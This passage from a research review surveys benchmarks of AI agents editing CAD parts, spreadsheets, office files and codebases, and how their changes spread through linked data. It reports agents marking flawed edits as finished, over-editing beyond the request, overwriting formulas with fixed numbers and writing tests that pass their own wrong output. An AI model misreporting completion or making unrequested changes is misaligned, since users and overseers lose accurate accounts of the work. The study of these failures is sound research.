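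In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues removed the constraints from each history and had a fine-tuned AI model, Qwen3-8B, write new ones without seeing the planned edit. In the best setting, 52.4% of the academic edits and 29.0% of the industrial ones succeeded. These figures count many parts that failed before the edit, because the model's answer was unusable or its constraints would not run or distorted the starting shape. When the starting shape was correct, 85% of the academic edits and 56% of the industrial ones succeeded.

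Some failures were small. In one part, the new constraints scored 0.955 out of 1 for matching the originals, but a circle and an arc that should have shared a centre had centres 0.289 mm apart, well over the 0.01 mm tolerance. In another, making a lug narrower left its hole off-centre, much like the first plate in the table.

The preservation checks cover only the edited sketch and leave out mirror constraints, which are often used to keep holes centred. If only a mirror constraint centred the holes in the plate, the checks could miss its loss.

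Cheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling*, increased every extrusion depth by 10% in 100 parts that an AI system called DIP-CAD had built from pictures. They made the same edit to the original parts and compared the results using intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that two solids share divided by the total volume they cover. IoU is 1 when the solids are identical.

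One ablation test removed the constraints that tie a sketch to geometry outside it, such as those that keep a rib attached to its base. Without them, the share of parts that rebuilt without errors after the edit fell from 100% to 89%. Comparing the original shapes would hardly have revealed this problem, because the average IoU before the edit fell only from 0.473 to 0.470.

The 10% test misses other faults. On the plate, it would increase the thickness from 10 mm to 11 mm and leave the width alone, so all three versions in the table would pass. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such scores cannot fully show whether a model preserves design intent, the relationships its designer wanted to keep. They also followed one part through a series of changes to its sketches, depths, fillets and angles for this reason. The part updated without visible breaks, but it is a single example.

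Changing one parameter can also alter features that should stay fixed. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) had eight language models write programs for 300 parts, then changed one parameter in each program. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 41.4% of the tests it could be scored on. In one failure, the parameter for a flange's radius also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The part rebuilt at every size, but at the smallest radius the simulated stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference design.

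### How well agents edit existing parts

Most CAD tasks involve adapting an existing design, according to McCarthy and Perrett (2026) of Autodesk Research. *neuralCAD-Edit* (Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy, 2026) tests this kind of work with 192 requests from ten professional designers, who made them as if asking a colleague for a change. Some typed their requests, and others spoke while pointing at the model or drawing on it. The designers expected each edit to take a professional about two, five or ten minutes.

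A second designer and three AI models each carried out every request. The models could run scripts, look at the result and try again. Five CAD experts then rated every edit on how well it followed the request and on the quality of the work. An edit counted as acceptable only if it scored at least 5 out of 7 on both.

| Editor | Acceptable edits | Valid CAD models |
|---|---|---|
| Second designer | 78% | 100% |
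| GPT 5.2 | 25% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 42% |

These AI models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Almost all of GPT 5.2's edits produced valid geometry, but only a quarter were acceptable, so valid geometry is weak evidence that an edit is right. When asked to add rotors and arms to a drone, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made the right number of copies but put them in the wrong places and reported the task as finished. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped trying to edit a gear and generated a new one from scratch, which risks losing every detail that the request didn't mention.

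AI judges were not a reliable substitute for the experts. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 93% of GPT 5.2's edits. GPT 5.2 was much stricter. It accepted 30% of its own edits, but also only 45% of the second designers' edits.

Half of the original CAD models were parametric, but the benchmark doesn't score whether they could still update after the edit. The experts' ratings can't show this either, because the experts saw seven still views of each result. The AI models also received and returned STEP files, which describe the finished shape without its editable sketches and history.

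Singh and colleagues test preservation more directly. They gave the same eight models the source of each of the 300 parts and one requested change, then used hidden checks to test whether the model had made the change and kept specified features the same. The models passed between 59.3% and 72.3% of the edits. GPT-5.2 passed 70.3%, far above its 25% in the Autodesk study. One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues supplied editable source and checked a fixed list of properties, while the Autodesk designers could reject an edit for anything they noticed.

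### Why a high shape score can hide a bad edit

Zheng and colleagues built an agent designed to propagate changes. Before editing, it identifies which features the change affects and which others must change with them. It then runs the edit in CAD software and, if the result fails the agent's checks, tries to repair it.

Zheng and colleagues built a test set of 300 edits: 100 to single dimensions, 100 to structures such as sketches and extrusions, and 100 to large parts of the model. For each edit, they took a real model as the correct answer and altered it to create the starting point. When they altered a dimension, a solver adjusted the related geometry according to the existing constraints, so a correct edit may have to change more than the dimension in the request.

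The agent, which uses GPT-5.5, produced a valid model 99.7% of the time, with an average IoU of 90.61 out of 100. An earlier system, CAD-Editor, produced a valid model 73.7% of the time, with an average IoU of 49.01, but it was at a disadvantage because it cannot represent exact dimensions. On 100 of CAD-Editor's own test cases, the gap was much smaller, with an average IoU of 63.38 for the agent and 58.75 for CAD-Editor. The IoU averages in both tests exclude invalid results.

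An IoU of about 90 sounds close to correct, but the plate shows what it can hide. Suppose an agent widens the plate to 120 mm and leaves the holes at 30 mm and 70 mm. Each hole has an area of about 78.5 square millimetres, and the wrong holes touch the correct ones without overlapping them. The thickness cancels out, so

IoU = (120 × 60 − 4 × 78.5) / (120 × 60) ≈ 0.956.

With both holes in the wrong place, the plate scores 95.6 out of 100, more than the agent's average. Even the unedited 100 mm plate would score 79 if its left edge lined up with the reference.

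A plate with the right shape scores 100 even if the agent has deleted all its constraints. Zheng and colleagues' other shape measures have the same limitation. These scores therefore support the claim that the agent usually produces the right shape, but don't show that the edited parts keep their design intent.

A stronger test would change another dimension after an agent edits a part, to see whether the rest adjusts to match. None of these studies reports a score for such a test. Dong and colleagues change a dimension after an AI writes the constraints, and Cheng and colleagues do so after an AI builds the part, but neither study starts with an agent's edit to an existing design.

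### Assemblies and parts in separate files

If the plate is part of an assembly and bolts to a bracket in another file, the 40 mm hole spacing must match in both files. An agent that opens only the plate cannot check that it does.

Half of the models in the Autodesk study are assemblies, but Perrett and colleagues break down their main results by request type and difficulty, not by whether the model is an assembly. Zheng and colleagues leave complex assemblies to future work.

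Singh and colleagues tested whether AI models can recognise how two parts fit together. For each of 120 pairs, a model had to choose the faces or edges that meet, name the type of joint, locate it and predict how the parts can move. In its first answers, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right faces or edges for 62.5% of the pairs. It got both these and the type of joint right for only 23.3%, and everything right for 15.8%. The test did not involve editing, but an agent that misidentifies a joint is unlikely to make the other changes needed when one of the parts changes.

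Systems that create assemblies from scratch have related problems. According to *ASSEMCAD* (2026), language models often write code for assemblies that look plausible but join the wrong parts, such as bolts to gear teeth. The code may also declare a connection at a hole that the software failed to cut. *ArtiCAD* (2026) reports that direct references to faces on other parts are unstable, and gives each connection its own coordinate frame instead.

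*From Static Models to Editable CAD* (2026) describes a system in which CAD software measures the parts and lists the possible joints, and a language model may only choose from that list. Two parts qualify for a bolted joint only if their holes match in number, diameter and distance from one another. This check would reject the second plate in the table, whose holes are 60 mm apart. The first plate would pass because its holes are still 40 mm apart, but it would sit 10 mm off-centre on the bracket.

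The system also links dimensions that several parts share and checks how far a user can adjust them before the parts no longer fit. But none of the editing benchmarks has an agent change a part in one file and then checks the mating part in another.

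## Editing spreadsheets and linked office files

Spreadsheet programs recalculate formulas whenever an input changes, so they handle much of the propagation that an agent has to do itself in a building model. This works only if every formula refers to the right cells. An edit can break a reference and still leave a plausible number, often on a sheet the agent didn't edit.

### The formula graph

A formula that adds B2 and B3 depends on both cells, and other formulas may depend on its result. These dependencies form the workbook's formula graph, with an arrow from each cell to every formula that uses it. When someone changes a cell, the program follows the arrows and recalculates every formula that depends on it, directly or indirectly, updating each formula's inputs first.

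The example below has five cells on three sheets. A salesperson earns a tenth of total sales as commission, and the summary shows what is left. Someone then corrects January's sales from 400 to 500.

| Cell | Contents at the start | Before | After, formulas intact | After, total typed in as a number | After, range misses January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales!B2 (January) | 400 | 400 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
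| Sales!B3 (February) | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Sales!B4 (total) | =SUM(B2:B3) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Commission!B2 | =Sales!B4/10 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| Summary!B2 (net) | =Sales!B4-Commission!B2 | 900 | 990 | 900 | 540 |

When the formulas are intact, the correction updates all three results. In the next column, an agent had earlier replaced the total's formula with the number 1,000. That number was correct at the time, so comparing values would not have revealed the fault. But the total no longer updates when January's figure changes, and two other sheets are now out of date. In the last column, the total's range starts one row too late. None of these cells shows an error message.

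Inserting a row can do similar damage. Suppose someone adds March sales of 500 to the original workbook, in a new row directly below February. The total moves down to B5 but still adds only the first two months, so it stays at 1,000 when it should be 1,500, and the net figure stays at 900 when it should be 1,350. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Excel, Google Sheets and Apple's Numbers do not extend a range to cover a row inserted next to it, although Excel displays a warning in the formula's cell.

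An agent can make this worse if it edits the workbook through openpyxl, as many do. This Python library moves cells when it inserts a row but does not adjust the formulas that refer to them. The commission formula would still refer to B4, which would now hold March's sales. Commission would come to 50 and the net figure to 450.

### Most cells right, most workbooks wrong

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 321 tasks from business finance. The average task involves a workbook with 11.8 sheets and changes 593.5 cells. Finance professionals built complete workbooks from company filings and similar data, then removed parts for the models to fill in or planted errors for them to find. The models could run code and view the sheets for up to 50 rounds.

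The benchmark, released in June 2026, has two main scores. The cell score is the share of target cells that a model gets right. Target cells are those whose value or formula differs between the starting workbook and the reference answer. Strict success requires every cell in the workbook to match the reference, including cells the model should leave unchanged. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models.

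| Type of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells changed | Target cells right | Tasks wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Complete a financial model | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Find and fix errors | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| All, including 24 chart tasks | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% |

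The two overall scores cover slightly different tasks because the chart tasks have no cell score. Excluding the chart tasks, Claude got 97 of 297 workbooks completely right, or 32.7%.

Claude got 34% of the financial models entirely right, although they averaged more than a thousand changed cells, so its errors must cluster heavily. The formula graph probably explains much of this, because correcting one formula can change the values of hundreds of target cells, and getting it wrong can make all of them wrong. In the financial models that Claude failed, it still got about 84% of the target cells right on average, so someone who received one of these workbooks would have to find the errors among many correct figures.

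Harnesses with similar cell scores can also differ in strict success. Zhu and colleagues ran another model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 of the tasks. The cell scores were within about four percentage points of one another, but strict success ranged from 8.66% to 15.45%.

Agents do much better on isolated requests. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), the predecessor of this benchmark, contains 912 questions from Excel forums, with an average of about 1.4 sheets per file. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that an agent from the software company GRID that recalculates with a spreadsheet engine scored 91.25% on a verified set of 400 questions.

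### Too little inspection and the wrong cells

Zhu and colleagues read a sample of Claude's failed runs and defined six categories of failure. They used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to assign each failed run to one category. The two most common were insufficient inspection, when the model starts editing before reading enough of the workbook, and wrong target selection, when it makes the right kind of edit in the wrong cells.

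In one run, Claude had to fill six groups of empty cells in a banking model. It wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but didn't check which rows of the workbook held those figures, and only 3 of the 73 target cells were correct. Filling the cells also broke some existing formulas that had relied on the empty cells counting as zero.

In a model of Procter & Gamble's finances, Claude wrote a debt-to-equity formula by copying part of a neighbouring ratio. The copied part included short-term borrowing, which the reference answer leaves out, so one result was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. Analysts use both definitions, but the benchmark accepts only the one without short-term borrowing. Claude still got 88% of the target cells right.

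An agent can find a fault and still fail to repair it. In a 13-sheet model of the car-service company Monro, Claude correctly traced three cases of double counting but fixed only two. It left the third unchanged because it had grouped that case with patterns that might have been intentional. As a result, a cell further down the balance sheet showed 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.

Claude also over-edited. When asked to correct font colours, it changed unrelated formulas and turned an input of −0.3 into 0.3 in a cell that needed only a blue font.

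Visible errors were the hardest to fix. Claude got 86.6% of target cells right when the planted fault was a wrong plus or minus sign, and 39.5% when it was a fixed number inside a formula. It got only 18.4% right when formulas displayed errors such as #REF!, which marks a reference to a cell that no longer exists. These errors are easy to notice, but they usually spread to every formula downstream, so the agent still has to trace them back to the source.

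Exact matching can reject valid alternatives, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The cell score may also be too lenient in some cases. It compares computed values, so a correct number typed over a formula could pass.

More recent agents have scored higher. The spreadsheet agent from WPS AI, a Chinese office assistant, led the benchmark's full leaderboard in September 2026 with 50.86%, according to Zhang Zhifeng's *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (2026). The article compares the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 and other models from the original test, so it doesn't show how the newest general-purpose models would do.

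### One correction in several files

The formula graph usually covers only one workbook. A chart in a presentation often has its own copy of the data, and a sentence in a report that quotes a total is plain text. Neither changes when someone corrects the workbook, so an agent has to update each separately.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tests this kind of work with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks. In one, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours. Two digits are swapped, and the approved records give 20,075,477. The agent must correct the workbook, the chart in the presentation and the conclusions that depend on the figure, without changing the raw source records or the figures for other states and months.

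Wu and Wu ran the tasks on the commercial agents WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, and all three passed the California task. The results come from September 2026. They are not a controlled comparison, because the agents had different rules for retries and for choosing which output to submit.

Strict success rates fell sharply as the tasks involved more files. On 50 easy tasks, each a small edit to one file, WorkBuddy passed 86%, Codex 84% and Doubao 58%. On 70 medium tasks, some of which involve linked files, they passed 52.9%, 62.9% and 50.0%, respectively. Each of the 50 hard tasks involves a workbook, a presentation and a document. The agents returned a valid set of all three files for at least 92% of these tasks, but no agent passed any of them.

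Wu and Wu do not report rates of under-editing and over-editing. Their closest figures are for the medium tasks, where they scored required changes and preservation separately for two of the agents. The split for Codex can be calculated from their published totals.

| Result on the 70 medium tasks | WorkBuddy | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 37 | 44 |
| Failed only on required changes | 11 | 17 |
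| Failed only on preservation | 8 | 5 |
| Failed on both | 14 | 4 |

WorkBuddy therefore failed on required changes in 36% of the tasks and on preservation in 31%, while Codex failed in 30% and 13%. These figures only roughly measure under-editing and over-editing, because an agent can fail on required changes by entering a wrong value in the right place, and on preservation by making a harmless change to the file's structure.

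Some of the missed changes followed from a new rule. WorkBuddy correctly revised a report to say that a flight counts as delayed if it is 15 minutes or more late, but the summary and timeline still described a flight exactly 15 minutes late as on time.

In another task, WorkBuddy produced the right numbers but failed the check that they would update when the source data changed. The person who ran the agent reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed number, as in the sales example. People can easily miss this in a finished sheet. In *Finch* (2025), a benchmark built mostly from real company files, human reviewers overlooked formulas that had become fixed numbers, and an AI judge later caught them.

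Codex's failures on the easy tasks were less serious. It made every requested change, but in eight workbooks a hidden sheet became visible. This is a preservation failure under the benchmark's rules, though many users might not mind.

The zero on the hard tasks also needs careful interpretation, because each task has dozens of checks and some checks on the medium tasks were clearly too strict. One rejected Codex's chart because the chart used the exact approved figure of 20.075477 million megawatt-hours instead of the reference's rounded 20.0755 million. Another required a particular Chinese phrase and rejected a note that said the same thing in different words. No independent reviewers have judged the agents' files, so nobody knows how many of the rejected results would be acceptable in practice.

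Strict preservation checks cannot explain the whole result, because none of the hard outputs passed all the checks on required changes either. The average score on those checks was between 35 and 44 out of 100.

### What linked files add to the difficulty

*EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 60 tasks each for presentations, documents, spreadsheets and combinations of these, and it gives partial credit. The best pairing of model and harness scored 46.76 out of 100 on spreadsheets but only 30.62 on tasks that combine file types. The lower score doesn't by itself show that the links between files are the problem, because a task with three files also contains more work than a task with one.

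Disagreement between files was among the rarest faults the checks recorded. It appeared in at most 2.5% of the 240 tasks for any of the eight combinations tested, while wrong facts and calculations appeared in 15% to 56%. The figure is low partly because three quarters of the tasks do not combine file types. If all the cases came from the other 60 tasks, 2.5% overall would mean 10% of those. Also, if an agent copies a wrong total into every file, the files still agree, so the error would count only as a wrong fact.

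Liu and colleagues also tried two methods of improving a harness with feedback from single-file tasks. One raised the score on new single-file tasks by 4.90 points but raised the score on combined tasks by only 0.03. The other raised the single-file score by 2.64 points and lowered the combined score by 1.72, although its harness crashed on 17 of the 60 combined tasks. The evidence is limited because each method was run only once, but it suggests that getting better at each type of file does not necessarily help an agent keep several files consistent.

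An agent can go wrong before it edits anything. *Finch* attributes a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures to retrieving data from the wrong sheet, table or range. In one pricing sheet, a column's heading suggested a daily exposure to gas prices, but its formula represented payment timing over 55 days. A model that read only the heading would misunderstand every later calculation that used the column.

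Of the 172 workflows in *Finch*, 86.6% involve more than one file. The file count includes the reference answers, so this percentage may overstate how many workflows require an agent to carry information between files. The researchers labelled 36 of them as retrieving data across sheets or files.

### Preventing broken references in the format

Coblenz and colleagues instead changed what a formula can refer to. In an ordinary spreadsheet, a reference follows its data through some edits but not others. If someone inserts a row above B2, a formula that referred to B2 will refer to B3 and still use the same number. If someone sorts the table instead, the formula still refers to B2, whatever number is there now. Dollar signs, as in $B$2, do not prevent this, because they only affect how the formula is copied.

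Their prototype, Kale, allows references to single cells, whole rows and whole columns, but not to arbitrary blocks such as B2:B3. Kale gives every row a permanent identifier. An absolute reference uses this identifier, so it follows its row when someone sorts or moves the data. A relative reference keeps the same position relative to the formula, such as one row below. Names attached to cells also move with the data. In the sales example, a formula that totals the whole sales column would include March as soon as someone added it.

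To test the design, Coblenz and colleagues asked 25 people to edit spreadsheets, 12 in Google Sheets and 13 in Kale. The table shows how many ended up with a formula that the change had broken. It leaves out people who never finished the task or whose other mistakes prevented the problem.

| Change | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Add rows at both ends of a list of courses | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
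| Add students to a gradebook | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sort rows that a formula uses | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sort rows that contain named cells | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Move rows at the edge of a range | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Add a project score next to others in an average | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |

Kale eliminated the errors in the first four cases. In the last case, the formula averaged only some of the cells in each row. Kale had no way to refer to those cells as a group, so people had to add the new score to the formula themselves, and most didn't notice that they needed to.

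The two errors with moved rows came from Kale's design. The participants had to swap the values in two rows and did so by changing the job titles and moving the rows. Kale's references followed the moved rows, so the average kept using the old values instead of the new ones. Preserving a formula's references helps only if the person editing wants the formula to keep using the same data.

The restrictions require extra work, but the amount seems manageable. Coblenz and colleagues converted 60 existing spreadsheets to Kale's references, taking a median of 15 minutes each. None of the 60 had references between sheets, which are common in the financial workbooks described above.

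The study did not allow participants to use generative AI and did not test AI agents. An agent that edited a workbook through Kale should get the same protection, because the references themselves provide it. But Kale would not stop an agent from typing a number over a formula or choosing the wrong row in the first place, and it does not control a copy of the figure in a presentation.

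## Editing codebases

When someone changes a function, calls to it use the new version, but the code around those calls stays the same. An agent has to find the code that relied on the old behaviour and rewrite it.

### How a change to one function reaches other files

Suppose an online shop has a function called `discount`, which returns 10 for a customer who gets 10% off. A developer asks an agent to make it return the fraction 0.10 instead. The agent changes the function and updates the tests for that file, and they all pass. But the invoice code, in another file, still calculates the amount to charge as

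price × (100 − discount) / 100.

For a €200 order, the calculation used to give 200 × 90 / 100 = €180. It now gives 200 × 99.9 / 100 = €199.80. The code doesn't crash, and a type checker, which looks for values of the wrong kind, reports no error because 10 and 0.10 are both numbers.

The invoice code is a caller, meaning it uses the function. The same change can also affect other files through a subclass (a variant of a class that replaces some of its functions) and in several other ways.

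| Link | In the shop's code | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The invoice code subtracts the discount from 100 | A €200 order costs €199.80 instead of €180 |
| Subclass | The wholesale version of the pricing class has its own `discount`, which returns 15 | Code that now expects a fraction takes 1,500% off |
| Configuration | A settings file caps discounts at 30 | The cap never applies, because every fraction is below 30 |
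| Data format | A nightly export sends the discount to an accounting system that expects a percentage | The accounts show 0.1% instead of 10% |
| Duplicated logic | The website has its own copy of the discount rule | No harm yet, but if the discount rises to 12%, the website will still show 10% |

A search for the word `discount` would find the invoice code, the wholesale class and the export, but it could miss the cap if the settings file uses another name for it. Neither this search nor an impact analysis tool that traces calls within the codebase can show what the accounting system requires.

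If the agent had renamed the function, the change would have been easier to catch, because a Java compiler would have rejected every caller that still used the old name. But the types don't show that the number is a percentage, just as they usually don't show that a returned list is sorted.

### When almost every edit triggers a warning

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, so a refactored file should still work with all its callers. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson tested this with five language models and 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026). They chose files that had code-quality warnings and visible links to other files.

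Each model received one file, details of the code that depends on it, and instructions to preserve whatever other files use. It returned only a new version of that file, so it could not update any callers. The 1,500 attempts produced 1,455 complete files, which went through three automatic checks.

| Check | What triggers it | Files affected |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | A change to a method that callers use, to a public method's inputs or outputs, to a constructor or to an annotation; or at least five changes to imports and other dependencies | 1,365 (93.8%) |
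| Behavioural-equivalence indicator | A change to error handling, conditions or important calls | 290 (19.9%) |
| Broken callers | A known caller uses a method that no longer exists | 106 (7.3%) |

All three checks read the code without running it. For 65 of the files, Waseem and colleagues also had conclusive results from the projects' own tests. Sixty files passed, and the rules had flagged 50 of those as high risk. Even if the rules had also flagged all five failures, 50 of the 55 flagged files (91%) would have passed. With so many files flagged, a reviewer can't tell which ones to read first.

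When Waseem and colleagues raised the threshold for dependency changes from 5 to 20, the high-risk share among the 864 files with detailed records fell only from 93.8% to 82.6%. The rule about changes to methods that callers use was also very broad. Among 749 of the rewrites, it flagged 514, but the third check found a broken caller in only 49. The software recognised methods and callers by matching text patterns, which may have caused some false alarms.

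However, the tests don't prove that the flagged files were safe. They cover only 4.5% of the rewrites and may not run the callers. Waseem and colleagues also did not compile any of the rewritten projects. The rules can also miss real faults. The change to `discount` keeps the function's name, inputs and imports, so neither the high-risk rules nor the broken-caller check would flag it.

File rewrites found to break at least one caller tended to remove more code smells (patterns that quality tools flag as poor design) than other rewrites did. One possible reason is that bigger rewrites both remove more smells and break more callers.

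Waseem and colleagues also compared a single prompt with a multi-agent workflow that had separate steps for planning, rewriting and checking. Across 705 pairs matched by file and model, the rules flagged 660 files under each method. The single prompt produced 57 files with broken callers and the workflow produced 49. The behavioural indicator flagged 138 files from the single prompt and 152 from the workflow. None of these differences was statistically significant.

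The workflow returned a complete file more often, in 749 of 750 attempts compared with 706. But it did not keep repairing a file until it passed the checks, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from agents that compile, test and correct their work.

### Bugs that need edits in several places

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs, each of which the original developers had fixed by changing at least two separate blocks of code. The agents all used 2025 models, which are now well behind the best. A bug counted as fixed if every test passed afterwards.

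| Agent and model | Bugs fixed | Average change in failing tests | Patches that increased failures | Worst patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 2.17 fewer | 1.7% | 80 more |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | 2.16 fewer | 2.5% | 47 more |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 2.10 more | 11.3% | 488 more |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 1.50 more | 10.4% | 543 more |

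On average, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code left more tests failing than they started with. But most of each agent's net increase came from one patch that broke hundreds of tests. Without its worst patch, each agent's average increase would have been much smaller, at about 0.1 failing tests for Qwen Code and 0.8 for Gemini CLI.

Nashid and colleagues also grouped the bugs by how far apart the developers' edits were.

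| Where the edits are | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 65 | 100% | 92.3% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| One file | 201 | 93.0% | 84.6% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Neighbouring files | 72 | 87.5% | 90.3% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| Distant files | 51 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 35.3% | 23.5% |
| Scattered across the project | 15 | 86.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |

The two weaker agents did clearly worse when a fix went beyond one file. The pattern is uneven for the stronger two. Codex fixed a larger share of the bugs in distant files than of those in a single file, and the most scattered group has so few bugs that each one changes the fix rate by almost seven percentage points.

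Nashid and colleagues also scored how much the edits for each bug differed from one another, based on their wording, their structure and whether they were in different files. For all four agents, the median score was higher for the bugs they failed to fix than for the ones they fixed.

Every agent failed to fix the same 12 bugs, and seven of those needed edits in only one file. Eight of the 12 came from a single project, JacksonDatabind, where much of the behaviour depends on annotations and on types chosen while the program runs. These dependencies are hard to see from the text of the code.

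The scores are high partly because the agents had a lot of help. On the Java bugs, which make up 92% of the set, they could run the failing tests any number of times, and passing those tests was also the measure of success. An agent that overlooked code that depended on its edit would often have seen a test fail and could try again.

### Newer models and larger changes

More recent benchmarks use bigger changes and usually hide the tests. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 refactorings from real projects in seven programming languages. The developers changed an average of 11.5 files in each, not counting tests. The largest refactoring, from NASA's F Prime flight software, changed 244 files, including tests. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 41.2%, but scored only 21.8% in a simpler harness.

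The main failure was under-editing. Agents often found and changed the core files but left call sites, configuration, documentation or test data unchanged. For the two models that Shi and colleagues examined, about 90% of patches changed ten files or fewer, while 90% of the developers' patches changed about 20 or fewer.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly reports that even the best model missed call sites in a meaningful share of refactorings. Success fell as the required change grew, but rose slightly for the largest tasks, many of which were mass renames. Repeating one simple edit in many places seems easier than making fewer, different edits that have to fit together.

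Newer models may handle edits to many files better. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that as the number of edited files grew, pass rates fell less steeply for newer models than for older ones. Part of the fall may occur because harder problems need more edits.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 120 features and bug fixes that each involve at least two repositories, which are separately stored codebases. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, got at least one repository entirely right in 83.3% of the tasks but completed only 42.5% of them.

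That gap doesn't by itself show that coordination is the hard part. The same agent succeeded in 64% of the individual repositories. If a task had two repositories and the results were independent, the agent would get both right about 40% of the time and at least one right about 87% of the time. Those rates are close to the measured results.

The records of what the agents did are more informative. Wang and colleagues sorted each failed run into one of three categories.

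| Reason for failure | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise that a repository needed a change | 37.7% | 37.4% |
| Recognised the change but never made it | 2.9% | 52.3% |
| Changed every repository but still failed the tests | 59.4% | 10.3% |

In one task for the error-tracking company Sentry, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add a feature to the company's Go, Python and Ruby libraries but changed only the Go one. In another, one Sentry program had to send details of an error to a second program. The agent made both programs use the error's name as plain text, although the task called for structured data. The tests it wrote also expected plain text, so they passed.

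GPT-5.6 Sol mostly preserved existing behaviour. It kept every pass-to-pass test passing in 91% of the repositories that had such tests, with a lower rate for new features (87%) than for bug fixes (95%).

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent one repository at a time, on 89 tasks whose instructions worked whether the repositories were given separately or together. This raised success on bug fixes from 34.5% to 44.8% but lowered it on features from 43.3% to 31.7%. Seeing one repository at a time helped the agent make changes it would otherwise have left out, but it also removed related code that could have shown it how a feature should behave.

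### Measuring over-editing block by block

Over-editing is harder to measure than under-editing, because a change that looks unnecessary may matter. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, November 2026) tested whether changes were needed by removing each part of a successful patch in turn. The study covers 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. Of these, 6,728 come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python tasks from real projects, and the rest from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five languages.

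The method splits a patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. Software then restores the original lines in one block, leaves the rest of the patch in place and reruns the task's tests. If a test fails, the block was needed. If all the tests still pass, the block counts as unneeded. The score for a patch is

necessity = needed blocks / all blocks.

In the paper's example, a function called `parse_date` should return nothing when given empty text, but raises an error. An agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, an extra check on the input's type, a logging line and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the patch scores 1/4.

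If two blocks each prevent the same error, the tests still pass when either one is removed alone, so the method counts both as unneeded even though the patch needs one of them. The method also covers only successful patches, so it leaves out any over-editing that made a task fail.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers outside test files, and 0.86 times as many when only code was counted. The overall ratio was 2.33, which makes the agents seem to over-edit heavily, but it includes the agents' tests and leaves out the developers'.

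Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, code 21% and documentation 13%. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the added tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

On average, about 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. The agents added 83% of these blocks while writing the fix and only 4% while exploring or reproducing the problem, so few were leftovers from debugging.

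Unneeded blocks of code can still cause harm. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the code with and without each unneeded block. In 89% of the cases they could test, the block changed what the code did, for example by hiding an error on an input that the task's tests didn't cover. If a caller relied on that error, it could now fail without anyone noticing.

### Whether agents over-edit more than developers

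On the basic check, an average of 11.3% of agents' code blocks were unneeded, slightly less than the 13.6% for developers. But the tests don't cover everything a developer meant to change, so some of the blocks counted as unneeded had a purpose. Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check, which counts a block as needed if it changes the code's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch does.

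| What counts as a needed block | Unneeded, agents | Unneeded, developers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it makes a test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| The same, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| The same as the first row, or it changes behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The stricter check reverses the comparison, but it favours developers because any developer's block that changes behaviour automatically matches the developer's patch, while an agent's block has to match someone else's solution. The last row removes that advantage and puts the agents slightly ahead again, although it also counts every unrequested change in behaviour as needed. The results therefore don't settle who over-edits more, but they show that agents often change behaviour that the developer left alone. Goel and colleagues found this in 45% of the unneeded blocks they tested.

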